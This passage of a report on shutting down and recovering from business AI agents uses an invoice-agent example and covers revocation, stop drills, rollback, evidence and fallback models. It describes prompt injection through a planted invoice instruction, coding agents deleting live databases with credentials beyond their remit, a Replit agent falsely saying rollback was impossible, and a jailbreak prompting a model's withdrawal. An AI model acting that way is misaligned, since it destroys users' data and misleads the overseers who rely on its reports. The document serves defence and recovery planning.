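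### A proposal for revocation along the whole chain

Credentials are hardest to cancel when agents pass rights to other agents, sometimes in other companies, without contacting the server that issued those rights. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation, the body behind Shared Signals, calls revocation across such chains "largely unsolved".

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which combines software with contract law. A company would register each agent and link it to the person or organisation responsible for it. The credentials of the agent and its sub-agents would all derive from that registration. When the company revokes the agent's authority, every derived credential becomes invalid, and a central system notifies checkpoints at the other organisations the agent deals with. Checkpoints that receive the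 message refuse any further action, but a checkpoint that misses it keeps accepting the credential until it expires. The longest possible delay is therefore still the credential's lifetime, as in the exposure formula.

An unregistered copy of the agent would have no derived credential to revoke. Participating organisations would refuse to deal with it without one, but it could still deal with anyone outside the scheme.

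The legal half of the proposal addresses agreements an agent makes after the company has revoked its authority, a problem that software alone can't solve. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing its authority has ended. If the invoice agent agrees new terms with a supplier five minutes after revocation, the supplier may be able to hold the company to them. AULA would record when the company revoked the authority and when each counterparty received the news, and the contract could treat that receipt as formal notice.

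The contract could also require a notice period, or time to fix a problem, before a revocation takes effect. A deployer should exclude suspected attacks from these delays, since each hour's wait would allow another 720 payments. AULA is so far only a design. Blycha and colleagues leave the detailed protocol specifications for later work and list empirical validation among the open questions.

### When a stop reaches too far

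Revoking everything an agent has authorised can stop work that should continue. Suppose an invoice agent's matching sub-agent also checks orders for the purchasing department, under separate authorisation from that department's own agent. If the company stops everything the invoice agent ever authorised, purchasing stops too. But if it looks only in its own systems for agents to stop, it may miss one at an outside bookkeeping firm whose only authority came from the invoice agent.

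Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose an exact rule for who should lose access. An agent should lose it only if every chain of authorisation leading to it depends on an authorisation that the company has withdrawn. Let *G* be the map of authorisations, *R* the ones being withdrawn, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a chain connects to a trusted starting point, such as a department head. Then

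*agents to stop = reach(G) \ reach(G without R)*,

where the backslash means "except those in". A program lists the agents with valid authority before the withdrawal, lists them again after it, and stops those that appear only in the first list. For a map of 2,000 agents, this took about two milliseconds.

The company must calculate the effects of all its withdrawals together. Suppose the invoice agent and the purchasing agent have both authorised the matching sub-agent, and the company withdraws both authorisations. A program that handles the two withdrawals separately will keep the sub-agent each time, because the other authorisation still counts as valid in each calculation. In randomly generated maps, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

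Liu and colleagues also replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 13 of which included an agent with more than one authoriser. They selected 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another valid authorisation. Revoking everything below the withdrawn authorisation disabled the shared agent every time, while their rule preserved it every time. A search confined to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another. These uniform results follow from how the methods work, and the workflows were controlled examples, so they are little evidence of how often companies would run into either problem. A survey of 28 open-source LangGraph applications offers a rough indication, as 31 of their 47 workflows had at least one step with more than one parent, although a step in a program is not always a separately authorised agent.

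The rule assumes that one valid authorisation is enough. If company policy requires both accounts and purchasing to approve the matching sub-agent, the sub-agent should stop as soon as either withdraws approval. An agent with valid authorisation can still be unsafe. An attacker who controlled the invoice agent may have planted instructions in the matching sub-agent's memory. Even though purchasing still authorises that sub-agent, the company should suspend it until someone has examined it, and warn purchasing that orders will be late.

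### Running a stand-down drill

Running a stand-down drill before an attack shows whether these measures work. The drill has to cover the whole group of agents at once, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together, as Homeland Security Newswire argues from the Hugging Face attack. For example, a sub-agent that is still running after the stop might pass its token back to the main agent.

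The invoice company could run the drill in the bank's test environment. All three sub-agents should be busy when the stop order comes, with payments in the queue, connections open and the evening job scheduled. Staff could also start an unregistered copy of the agent to see whether anyone finds it.

For the next stage, Lane reports Piszczek's method, in which testers use the agent's credentials on every route to every service, trigger the revocation, and keep sending requests until every route rejects them. They then try the refresh token, the sub-agents' tokens, the open connections, the queued jobs and any credentials the agent created for itself. Finally, they repeat the test under worse conditions, such as a lost revocation message, a wrong clock or an unavailable list of revoked tokens.

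The company should record:

- the time from the decision to the last request that any service accepted
- the number of actions that took effect after the decision
- agents, tokens and jobs that were missing from the map
- services whose state nobody could confirm
- healthy processes that stopped by mistake
- anything that had started again by the next morning

The slowest route matters more than the average, because an attacker needs only one route that still works. A target for revocation speed should also name the services it covers. Piszczek gives the example that, for sensitive changes, 99% of revocations should take full effect within five seconds in every region where the company operates. Lane notes that covering 99% of services is still a failure if the missing 1% is the payment system.

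One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop works. If a stop fails one time in ten, there is still about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five drills will all succeed. The company would need 29 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That is realistic only if it automates most of them and runs the full exercise, with staff and suppliers taking part, once or twice a year.

### How ready organisations are

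Figures on readiness come mostly from surveys, which record what people believe about their organisation. In the ISACA poll, more than half of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system. Okta reports from its 2025 *AI at Work* survey that 91% of organisations were deploying AI agents, but only 10% had a solid strategy for managing non-human identities, meaning the accounts and credentials that software uses. Okta has a commercial interest in that gap because it sells identity management software. An organisation without an overall strategy may also still be able to cancel one agent's token.

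Lane examined Germany's blueprint for a shared security architecture across its sixteen states and found it stronger than most. It requires that officials be able to revoke permissions instantly, and it adopts Shared Signals to notify other organisations when they do, although its designers plan to reassess whether the available software is mature enough. But the blueprint does not explain what happens to work already in progress when a permission is revoked, and Lane finds the same omission in nearly every other architecture.

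## Unfinished work and actions already taken

Revoking every token prevents the invoice agent from doing anything new, but the work it has already begun or finished remains. Gulf News points out that the business has to check whether each payment is pending, completed or can still be stopped. When the analyst orders the stop at 11:00, the invoice agent's work falls into four groups.

| State of the work | In the invoice agent | What staff can do |
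|---|---|---|
| Not started | Invoices waiting in the inbox | Leave them, or give them to a clerk |
| In progress | Payments the harness is preparing or sending | Let them finish, or cut them off and find out what happened |
| Sent but not final | Up to 180 payments waiting to go to the bank | Cancel them before the next transfer |
| Completed | Settled payments, delivered emails | Offset the effects with a new action, such as a refund |

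Staff should begin with the payments waiting to go to the bank, because these have a deadline. If the next transfer is at 11:15, one phone call could cancel a payment before then, but afterwards it will need a refund. The invoices in the inbox can wait, but someone should check where they came from before a clerk takes over, because the clerk may otherwise pay invoices sent by an attacker.

### Killing or draining

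An immediate kill ends the agent's processes wherever they are. To drain an agent, the harness stops accepting new work, lets running steps finish, and ends anything still running after a time limit.

Suppose each payment takes 10 seconds from the first request to the entry in the accounts database. At 12 payments a minute, about two are in progress at any moment. An immediate kill leaves two payments whose outcome someone has to investigate, while a drain with a 30-second limit will normally leave none. If the payments are fraudulent, the drain costs at most about 600. A kill would not save all of that, because some requests may already have left the harness.

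Draining keeps the harm this small only if the harness refuses new work. An attacker who controls the harness can ignore the order to drain, so the company should still kill the agent if it suspects an attack. The company also has to define a step narrowly. If the harness treats the whole day's batch as one step, the agent will make six more payments before the time limit stops it.

### Transactions and checkpoints

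A database transaction groups several changes so that either all or none take effect. If the harness stops while the matching sub-agent is updating an invoice and its purchase order, the database discards the half-finished change. As TechTarget points out, a stop mid-transaction then loses only that transaction's data. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task, which becomes final only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the software restores the earlier state (a rollback) or compensates for the intermediate effects.

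However, a database can't roll back a payment at the bank. *Agent libOS* (2026) compares several systems for reliable execution and finds that neither a local transaction nor a log for replaying the agent's steps is enough to control effects outside the system.

Restoring a checkpoint also does not reverse actions already taken in other systems. An agent's checkpoint records where its task stood, and a database checkpoint preserves the data as it was at a given time. If staff restore the accounts database to its 10:45 state, up to 180 payments made since then will disappear from the company's records but not from the bank's. A restarted agent could then pay those invoices again.

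### Idempotency keys

If the harness sends a payment instruction and stops running before the reply arrives, the bank may have made the payment, refused it or not yet processed it. Sending the instruction again may pay the supplier twice, and doing nothing may leave the supplier unpaid.

An idempotency key removes most of this risk. The harness gives each payment a unique key, such as the supplier number combined with the invoice number, and saves it before sending the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the result of the first request instead of paying again. Every retry has to use the same key, because the system treats a request with a new key as a new payment. The key also does not prevent a second payment if a clerk pays the invoice through the bank's website, because that payment carries no key.

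Keys also expire, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an expired key does not justify a retry. If the payment system stores keys for 24 hours and the company stops the agent on Friday, resending the payment on Monday could pay the supplier twice.

Looking up the payment first is not always enough either, because the payment system may correctly report that no payment exists while the original request is still on its way. Staff therefore need to know the longest time an accepted request can take, wait until it has passed, and look again. If the provider offers no such limit, no keys and no reliable way to look up a payment, the outcome may stay unknown until someone resolves it with the bank.

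Zhu and colleagues compared recovery strategies on simulated tasks with failures of this kind. A safety check blocked each action unless the evidence ruled out a violation. In 28 of 37 cases, a planning program completed the work and had evidence that it was finished and safe. Three simpler strategies did equally well. In a separate test, two language models completed 9 of 58 runs when they had only the evidence, and 30 of 58 when the planner also recommended each next action.

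The planner had a full list of the ways each simulated service could behave, which no company has for its bank. Even so, the results suggest using tested rules instead of the model to decide on retries. About a quarter of the 37 cases remained unresolved under the best strategies, so a company also needs staff who can take over.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Once a payment has reached a supplier, the company can only offset it with another action. The saga pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, divides a long task into small steps and pairs each with a compensating action. For example, cancelling a flight compensates for booking it. If the task fails partway through, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

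*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds this mechanism to existing agent frameworks. RAC logs each tool call before making it and updates the log afterwards. To roll back, it uses the log to work out which actions depended on others, and reverses the dependent ones first. Ordinary software controls the process, because a model is more likely to make mistakes as failures and retries complicate the text it works from. On complex benchmark tasks, RAC outperformed recovery methods based on language models by a factor of 1.5 to 8 or more, in both time and the amount of text the models processed.

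A company would have to change two things in RAC before using it after a deliberate stop. When a call fails, RAC retries it and then looks for another tool. After a stop order, that would mean working around the stop. RAC also treats any tool without a known compensating action as having no lasting effects, a simplification that Perera and colleagues acknowledge. On that assumption, a misleading email to a supplier would need no follow-up.

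Compensation also requires working access, which the company has just taken away from the agent. *Agent libOS* treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. At the invoice company, a clerk or a recovery program should carry out the compensation with a different credential.

Suppose the stop comes after the agent has matched an invoice to its purchase order and sent the payment, but before it has updated the ledger, the company's record of its payments. Staff should proceed in this order:

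1. Block the invoice so that neither a clerk nor the evening job can pay it again.
2. Look up the payment using its idempotency key.
3. If the payment was correct and has gone through, add the missing ledger entry. Nothing needs reversing.
4. If the payment was wrong, reverse it before touching the match. Recall it if it is still pending. If it has settled, enter it in the ledger and ask for a refund.
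5. When the bank confirms the recall or the refund arrives, record that as well.
6. Only then undo the match and reopen the purchase order.

The agent never updated the ledger, so that step needs no compensating action. Undoing the match too early would make the purchase order look open while the money was still on its way, and someone could pay against it again. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues similarly restricts compensating for a step while a later step that depends on it is complete or pending.

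The order in which to reverse an agent's actions is easiest to establish if the agent finishes each outside action before starting the next. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) enforces this within each transaction, which slows the work somewhat. The invoice agent could follow the rule for each invoice and still handle several invoices in parallel. But if the purchasing department's agent has since used the same purchase order, reversing the invoice agent's work may disrupt purchasing, so the two departments have to coordinate.

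### Where reversal fails

Some effects have no adequate compensation.

| Completed action | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Email with wrong payment terms | Send a correction | The supplier has read it and may have acted on it |
| Settled payment to a genuine supplier | Ask for a refund or deduct it from the next invoice | Delay, or a dispute over the amount |
| Settled payment to a fraudster | Ask the bank to try to recover it | Loss of the money |
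| Customer data sent outside the company | Ask for deletion, change exposed passwords, warn the customers | Copies the company cannot find |

The compensating action can also fail. If the reply to a refund request gets lost, the company again doesn't know whether the request went through, so refunds need idempotency keys too.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether the company can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. This would help with an email containing customer data, but requiring approval for every routine message would be impractical.

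There has been little research on reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the invoice company discovers that a supplier's bank details were false, it can use these links to list every payment that relied on them.

### Delaying the point of no return

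Perez proposes that the law require a delay between certain risky instructions and their irreversible effects, so that an authorised person can intervene. A transfer would wait before settlement, a deleted file would stay recoverable, and a message would wait for release. Perez would limit the rule to actions harmful enough to justify the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

Suppose the payment system holds every payment for 15 minutes. In the earlier attack example, all 132 payments that the agent could issue before staff cut off its access, worth 39,600, would still be on hold. Staff would have to cancel those payments as well as revoke the token, or the money would leave when the hold ended. The existing system, which transfers payments every 15 minutes, does not give the same protection, because a payment approved at 11:14 waits only one minute.

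Holding payments helps only if someone discovers the problem before the hold ends. If a supplier phones on Thursday about payments that began going to the wrong account on Monday, only a three-day hold would have stopped the first of them. Holding every payment for three working days would keep 18,000 payments worth 5.4 million waiting. Suppliers would get their money late, and the company could lose discounts for prompt payment.

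Holding only payments to recently changed bank accounts would delay fewer payments and still catch this fraud. If these make up 1% of payments, a three-day hold would keep 180 payments waiting, worth 54,000 in total. The agent must not be able to release a held payment or change the rule that decides which payments are held.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database through a service that had no such delay. The company, PocketOS, makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, says the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, the agent found a credential that did not match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token from an unrelated file to send a deletion request to the hosting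 company, Railway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions.

The volume contained the live database. Deleting the volume took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with it. Nobody stopped the agent, and a kill switch would probably not have helped, because a single request did all the damage.

The latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

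Railway later recovered the database, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Abdelwahab. The company keeps offsite disaster backups even for customers who have not set up any backups, although Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and also delays the deletion of backups.

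Other customers could not rely on Railway to recover their deleted data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, less than two weeks before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deleting a volume this way was immediate and permanent. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.

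An agent's own account of the damage is a poor guide to what can be recovered. In July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. That October, Replit (2025) announced that it was keeping deleted databases recoverable for seven days.

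### Saving the evidence

Repairing the damage can destroy the evidence of what caused it. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, explains that a rollback also discards the context of the conversation with the AI. A company should therefore copy the evidence before it restores anything. For the invoice agent, staff should save:

- all text sent to and from the model, including the system prompt and anything that compaction has since removed
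- every tool call, with its time, contents, reply and idempotency key
- the agent's memory, checkpoints and queues, including the lists its sub-agents share
- the running processes, their open connections and a list of the credentials they use
- the versions of the model, the harness and the permission rules
- who ordered the stop, when, why and through which control

Text removed by compaction matters because it may contain the instruction the agent failed to follow, as in Yue's case.

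The harness should continuously send these records to a store where the agent's credentials let it add entries but not change or delete them. Perez warns that stopping an agent later does not protect records within its reach. A backup or log on the same volume as the live data may disappear along with that data, as PocketOS's backups did.

Killing a process quickly can destroy evidence because its working memory disappears when it ends. If the harness sends its log to the store every 10 seconds, a kill can erase the records of two payments made since the last send. The harness can prevent most of this loss by sending a log entry to the store before each tool call. Staff then need to check any payment whose entry has no result.

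Copying the working memory first would preserve more, but if the copy takes three minutes and the agent keeps running, an attacker can make 36 more payments, totalling 10,800. The company can avoid most of this loss by cutting off the agent's access before copying the memory. Staff first block the payment interface and the server's network connection. They then freeze the processes, which halts them but leaves their memory intact, copy that memory, and end the processes.

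This order also has drawbacks. Blocking the connection may interrupt a payment and leave its outcome unknown. The copied memory may contain customer data and working access tokens, so the company has to restrict access to it and revoke the tokens. If staff cannot cut off a hijacked payment agent's access within seconds, they should kill the agent immediately and rely on the records already in the outside store.

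## Keeping critical operations running while an agent is off

When the company turns off the invoice agent, another 6,000 invoices still arrive the next day, and some suppliers will halt deliveries if they are paid late. Someone has to work out which of the agent's tasks cannot wait, who or what will take them over, and how soon the replacement has to start.

### The minimum service

Continuity planners set a maximum tolerable downtime, which is the longest an activity can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. They also set a recovery time objective, which is the target time for getting the system or its replacement working. This has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because the replacement also needs time to clear the backlog.

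The accounts manager can set the minimum service and the tolerable downtime by listing the agent's tasks and asking who suffers if each one is an hour, a day or a week late. Suppose the company has to pay 10% of invoices on the day they arrive, but can leave another 20% for five working days and the remaining 70% for twenty. If 6,000 invoices arrive on the first day, the minimum service that day is 600 payments. The check for duplicates and altered bank details has no tolerable downtime, because it has to run whenever money goes out, whoever sends it.

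The manager should take the due dates from the company's own contracts and purchase orders, because a fraudster who learns that the company pays only urgent invoices during an outage will mark his invoice urgent.

The recovery time objective depends on how many people are available. Suppose the agent stops with 360 minutes of the 500-minute working day left and 432 of the day's 600 urgent invoices still unpaid or yet to arrive. A clerk who handles 80 invoices a day needs 6.25 minutes for each. Eight clerks would need about 338 minutes for all of them, so they would have to start within 22 minutes of the stop to finish that day. Twelve clerks would need 225 minutes and could start up to 135 minutes after it.

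### How many clerks it takes

Replacing the agent completely takes 75 clerks (6,000 invoices a day ÷ 80 per clerk). A company that bought an agent to do this work is unlikely to have 75 people free. Covering only the most urgent 10% takes eight clerks (600 ÷ 80 = 7.5), while the other 5,400 invoices a day join the backlog.

Eight clerks are enough only for a short outage, because the invoices that could wait on the first day become due later.

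| Working day of the outage | Payments due each day | Clerks needed | Backlog at the end of the period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 5 | 600 | 8 | 27,000 |
| 6 to 20 | 1,800 | 23 | 90,000 |
| 21 onwards | 6,000 | 75 | 90,000 |

The backlog also outlasts the outage. After three days it stands at 16,200 invoices, and the agent's normal output only just keeps up with new arrivals. Working an extra 100 minutes a day, the agent would clear 1,200 old invoices daily and catch up in 14 working days. Running around the clock, it could clear them all in two nights, but it would be making thousands of payments unsupervised just after an incident.

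These numbers hold only if the clerks can start at once. To do so, they need logins, authority to make payments and access to the list of paid invoices, all of which the company has to arrange beforehand.

### Comparing the fallbacks

The company can replace the agent with staff, fixed rules, an earlier version or another provider's model, or it can offer a reduced service. The switching times below are estimates for the invoice company and assume it has prepared the fallback.

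| Fallback | Time to switch | Loss of quality | Failures it may share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | An hour or two for people already trained, weeks for new ones | Far fewer invoices a day, and more slips as people tire | False supplier records, a broken accounts database |
| Fixed rules | Minutes | Only standard invoices go through | False supplier records, any login it shares with the agent |
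| Earlier version | Minutes, if it is still available | Weaker on difficult invoices, and old faults may return | The provider, the harness, the credentials, often the same susceptibility to planted instructions |
| Another provider's model | Minutes to hours | Unknown until the company tests it | The harness, the tools, the credentials, the stored memory |
| Reduced service | Minutes | Less urgent work waits | Those of whatever does the remaining work |

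A simple program with fixed rules can greatly reduce the number of clerks needed while an agent is off. It could pay an invoice if the supplier, amount and purchase order match the records and the supplier's bank details have not changed for 90 days. If 60% of invoices pass these checks, 2,400 a day remain and the full service takes 30 clerks instead of 75. But the program needs the supplier and amount as structured data. If invoices arrive as scanned letters, it depends on the reading sub-agent, which may also be off.

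A reduced service can also leave part of the agent running. If the fault lies only in the payment step, the agent can keep reading and matching invoices while six clerks approve the payments. If the company can't trust the agent's reading and matching either, it needs 75 clerks.

An earlier version of the agent is an attractive substitute because it has already worked in the same setting. Switching to it helps if a recent change caused the fault but makes things worse if the fault is older, as happened when Knight Capital went back to its old code.

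### Whether staff can still do the work

The rate of 80 invoices a day assumes practised clerks. If the clerks have not processed an invoice by hand for two years and manage only 50 a day, the urgent work takes 12 people instead of eight, and the full service takes 120.

Evidence on how much skill people lose comes mainly from other occupations. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

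An older experiment with pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others when automation takes over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

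Invoice clerks will probably remember how to enter a payment, but they may have lost the habit of noticing when a familiar supplier's invoice looks wrong. That would be a serious loss during an outage, when the agent's checks are also off.

Regular practice takes fairly little staff time. If 23 clerks each spend one day a month processing invoices by hand, that uses 23 working days, or slightly more than one full-time job. They should practise on real invoices, including some the agent found difficult, and the company can use their results to update the staffing calculation.

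### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 many companies had to find a fallback for the same model on the same evening. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and customers lost access to it three days later. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, was available only to a small group of customers. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 for professional work in fields such as finance, law and engineering, and noted that it could run for long periods without intervention. The model card in AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gave 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date.

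On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, contacted the US government. Amazon's researchers had reportedly used a series of prompts to obtain information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials, who spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

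An Anthropic source quoted by Axios said the government called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Some reports, including NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive, but on the Axios timeline that deadline had passed before the directive arrived. Either way, customers had at most a few hours' warning, on a Friday evening.

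The directive was an export control, a rule about who may receive a technology. It barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar.

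Business customers would have been particularly hard to sort by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that such a control can also cover models built into internal tools and autonomous agents, if foreign employees or contractors use them indirectly. A request from an invoice agent carries the company's API key but doesn't identify the nationality of the clerk who will read the answer.

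The effect on customers depended on how they accessed the model. The Estonian outlet am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* summarises Anthropic's notice to developers. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests to the model through the developer platform failed. New sessions in Anthropic's own products opened on the user's default model or on the older Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who started a new chat could therefore use a different model, while a company's agent that called Fable 5 by name stopped. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task.

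Customers who bought the model through another company also lost access. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept other Claude models available, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. AWS announced at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, in a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). A customer who had bought Fable 5 from both Anthropic and AWS to have two suppliers would have lost access through both.

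Many customers could easily switch to Anthropic's older models. Others, according to Axios, rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports that Suvrankar Datta's health-AI laboratory at Ashoka University dropped its plan to test Fable 5 on medical benchmarks and went back to Opus 4.8. Aryan Grover, who runs a legal technology start-up, feared that American competitors would get the better model back first.

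These accounts show disruption but little lasting damage. 石川 (2026), in *「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない？*, a report for the Japanese IT outlet @IT, judges that many companies felt no immediate effect because Fable 5 had been available for only about three days. Losing a model that they had built into their work for a year would have been harder. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July, twelve weekdays after it went offline, and by then an invoice company without a substitute would have needed 23 clerks.

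### Testing a substitute model

石川 reports that the research firm Forrester responded to the withdrawal by recommending that companies test fallback models in advance, list every workflow that names a particular model, and add a layer of software that can send work to different providers. Forrester also warns that replacing an American provider with a foreign one only exposes the company to a different government, and that the law may forbid a provider from telling customers about a suspension in advance.

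A company may depend on a model without having chosen it. The National Law Review advises customers to check aliases and routing rules as well as model names, since some integrations automatically adopt a provider's latest model. Purchased software can also depend on models the customer doesn't know about. Forrester suggests asking each supplier which models its product uses and whether the supplier has tested a plan for losing one.

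Connecting a second model takes little work, but the company can't assume that the agent will behave the same way. Its prompts, tools and permissions all need testing with the new model:

- **Prompts:** The instruction "flag unusual invoices" may lead one model to hold the payment and another to pay it and add a note.
- **Tools:** A German supplier's "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty. A model that reads it as one and a quarter will send the payment system a valid request for the wrong amount.
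- **Permissions:** A rule that blocks payments of 500 or more may have worked only because the old model never split a payment in two.

The terms of service can differ as well. GitHub required customers to let Anthropic keep Fable 5 prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, whereas the other Claude models in Copilot were offered without data retention. For business customers, Fable 5 was also off until an administrator enabled it. A company that discovers either condition during an outage may have to wait for its lawyers to review the terms or for an administrator to enable the model.

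To test a substitute model, the company can replay old invoices through the whole agent with a dummy payment system attached, and compare the results with what it should have paid. The test set should include duplicates, changed bank details and planted instructions, and it has to be large. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 ordinary invoices could still have an error rate as high as 1%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing. At full volume, a 1% error rate would mean 60 wrong payments a day. If the model makes no mistakes on 3,000 invoices, the plausible maximum falls to about six a day.

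The company has to repeat the tests because substitute models are retired too. Sonnet 4.6 was one of three Claude models that GitHub named as available on 12 June. GitHub retired it for most Copilot customers on 1 September, after announcing the retirement on 31 July and recommending Sonnet 5 instead (GitHub, 2026).

Whether a tested substitute is safe to use depends on why the agent is off. If the provider has withdrawn the model, switching to another provider's model solves the problem. If an attacker has stolen the payment token, changing the model doesn't help until the company revokes the token and gives the substitute a new one. If the attacker may have planted instructions in the agent's memory, the substitute should start with an empty memory or one that someone has checked. False bank details in the supplier database would mislead the clerks and any model.

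For the same reason, a harness should not switch models automatically after every kind of stop. Automatic switching suits an ordinary outage. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes one on 16 July 2026, when some requests to Fable 5 failed over four and a half hours, reaching 31% at the peak. Copilot users could avoid the problem by selecting another model or the automatic setting. But automatic switching would undo a deliberate block on the model, so the stop control should disable switching until someone has identified the cause.

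### Duties to keep a service going

Financial firms in the European Union have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its own business, breaching its regulatory obligations or harming the service to its clients. It has to identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them and test that plan. DORA does not single out AI models, but its broad definition of technology services would normally cover paid access to one.

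DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves away. The June withdrawal showed that this clause is of little use when a government orders the supplier to stop the same day. The bank then has to rely on the continuity plans that DORA separately requires, which it must test at least once a year. DORA also requires banks to consider, before signing a contract, whether they are relying too heavily on one supplier or on closely connected ones. A bank that buys the same model from both Anthropic and AWS should discover its overreliance at that stage.

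The duties are weaker outside finance. Perez finds that neither existing continuity law nor the new AI rules requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. US rules for health data, the electricity grid and banks already use recovery objectives, but they mostly cover restoring systems after an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would only have the government consider whether to require a move to a backup system or an earlier version.

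Perez therefore proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a defined minimum service whenever their AI is interrupted. Each sector's rules would set this minimum, which would be enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. The authority that supervises AI would also need a plan for continuing its own work if it ordered a system it relies on to be stopped.

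British financial regulation already includes a similar duty. Since March 2025, UK banks and insurers have had to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios, whatever the cause. These firms answer to their regulators, whereas Perez wants the institutions to owe the duty to the people they serve.

A duty to keep critical operations running while an agent is off costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because the institution has to keep trained people and tested substitutes that it seldom uses. It also has to decide which tasks the essential service includes. Even an office task such as paying invoices can be essential to a hospital, because a supplier of medicines may stop delivering if it isn't paid.

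## Deciding when and how to turn an agent back on

Working without the invoice agent gets harder in the second week, when the company needs 23 clerks instead of eight. By then the accounts manager will want the agent back, whether or not anyone knows why it went wrong. The conditions for its return are easier to set before anyone is waiting for it.

Suppose the security analyst shuts the agent down on a Thursday, after a supplier complains that its payments have been going to the wrong account since Monday. Staff find that an invoice from Monday contained a hidden instruction. The reading sub-agent followed it and stored a note that the supplier had changed banks. Returning the agent to service takes nine steps, some of which the company could have skipped if the alarm had been false.

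| Step | For the invoice agent | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the cause | Replay Monday's invoices in an isolated copy of the agent | Find the harmless explanation |
| 2. Repair it | Make the payment system refuse new bank details until a clerk has phoned the supplier | Skip, or correct the detector |
| 3. Check memory and stored instructions | Remove the false note and anything that relied on it | Skip |
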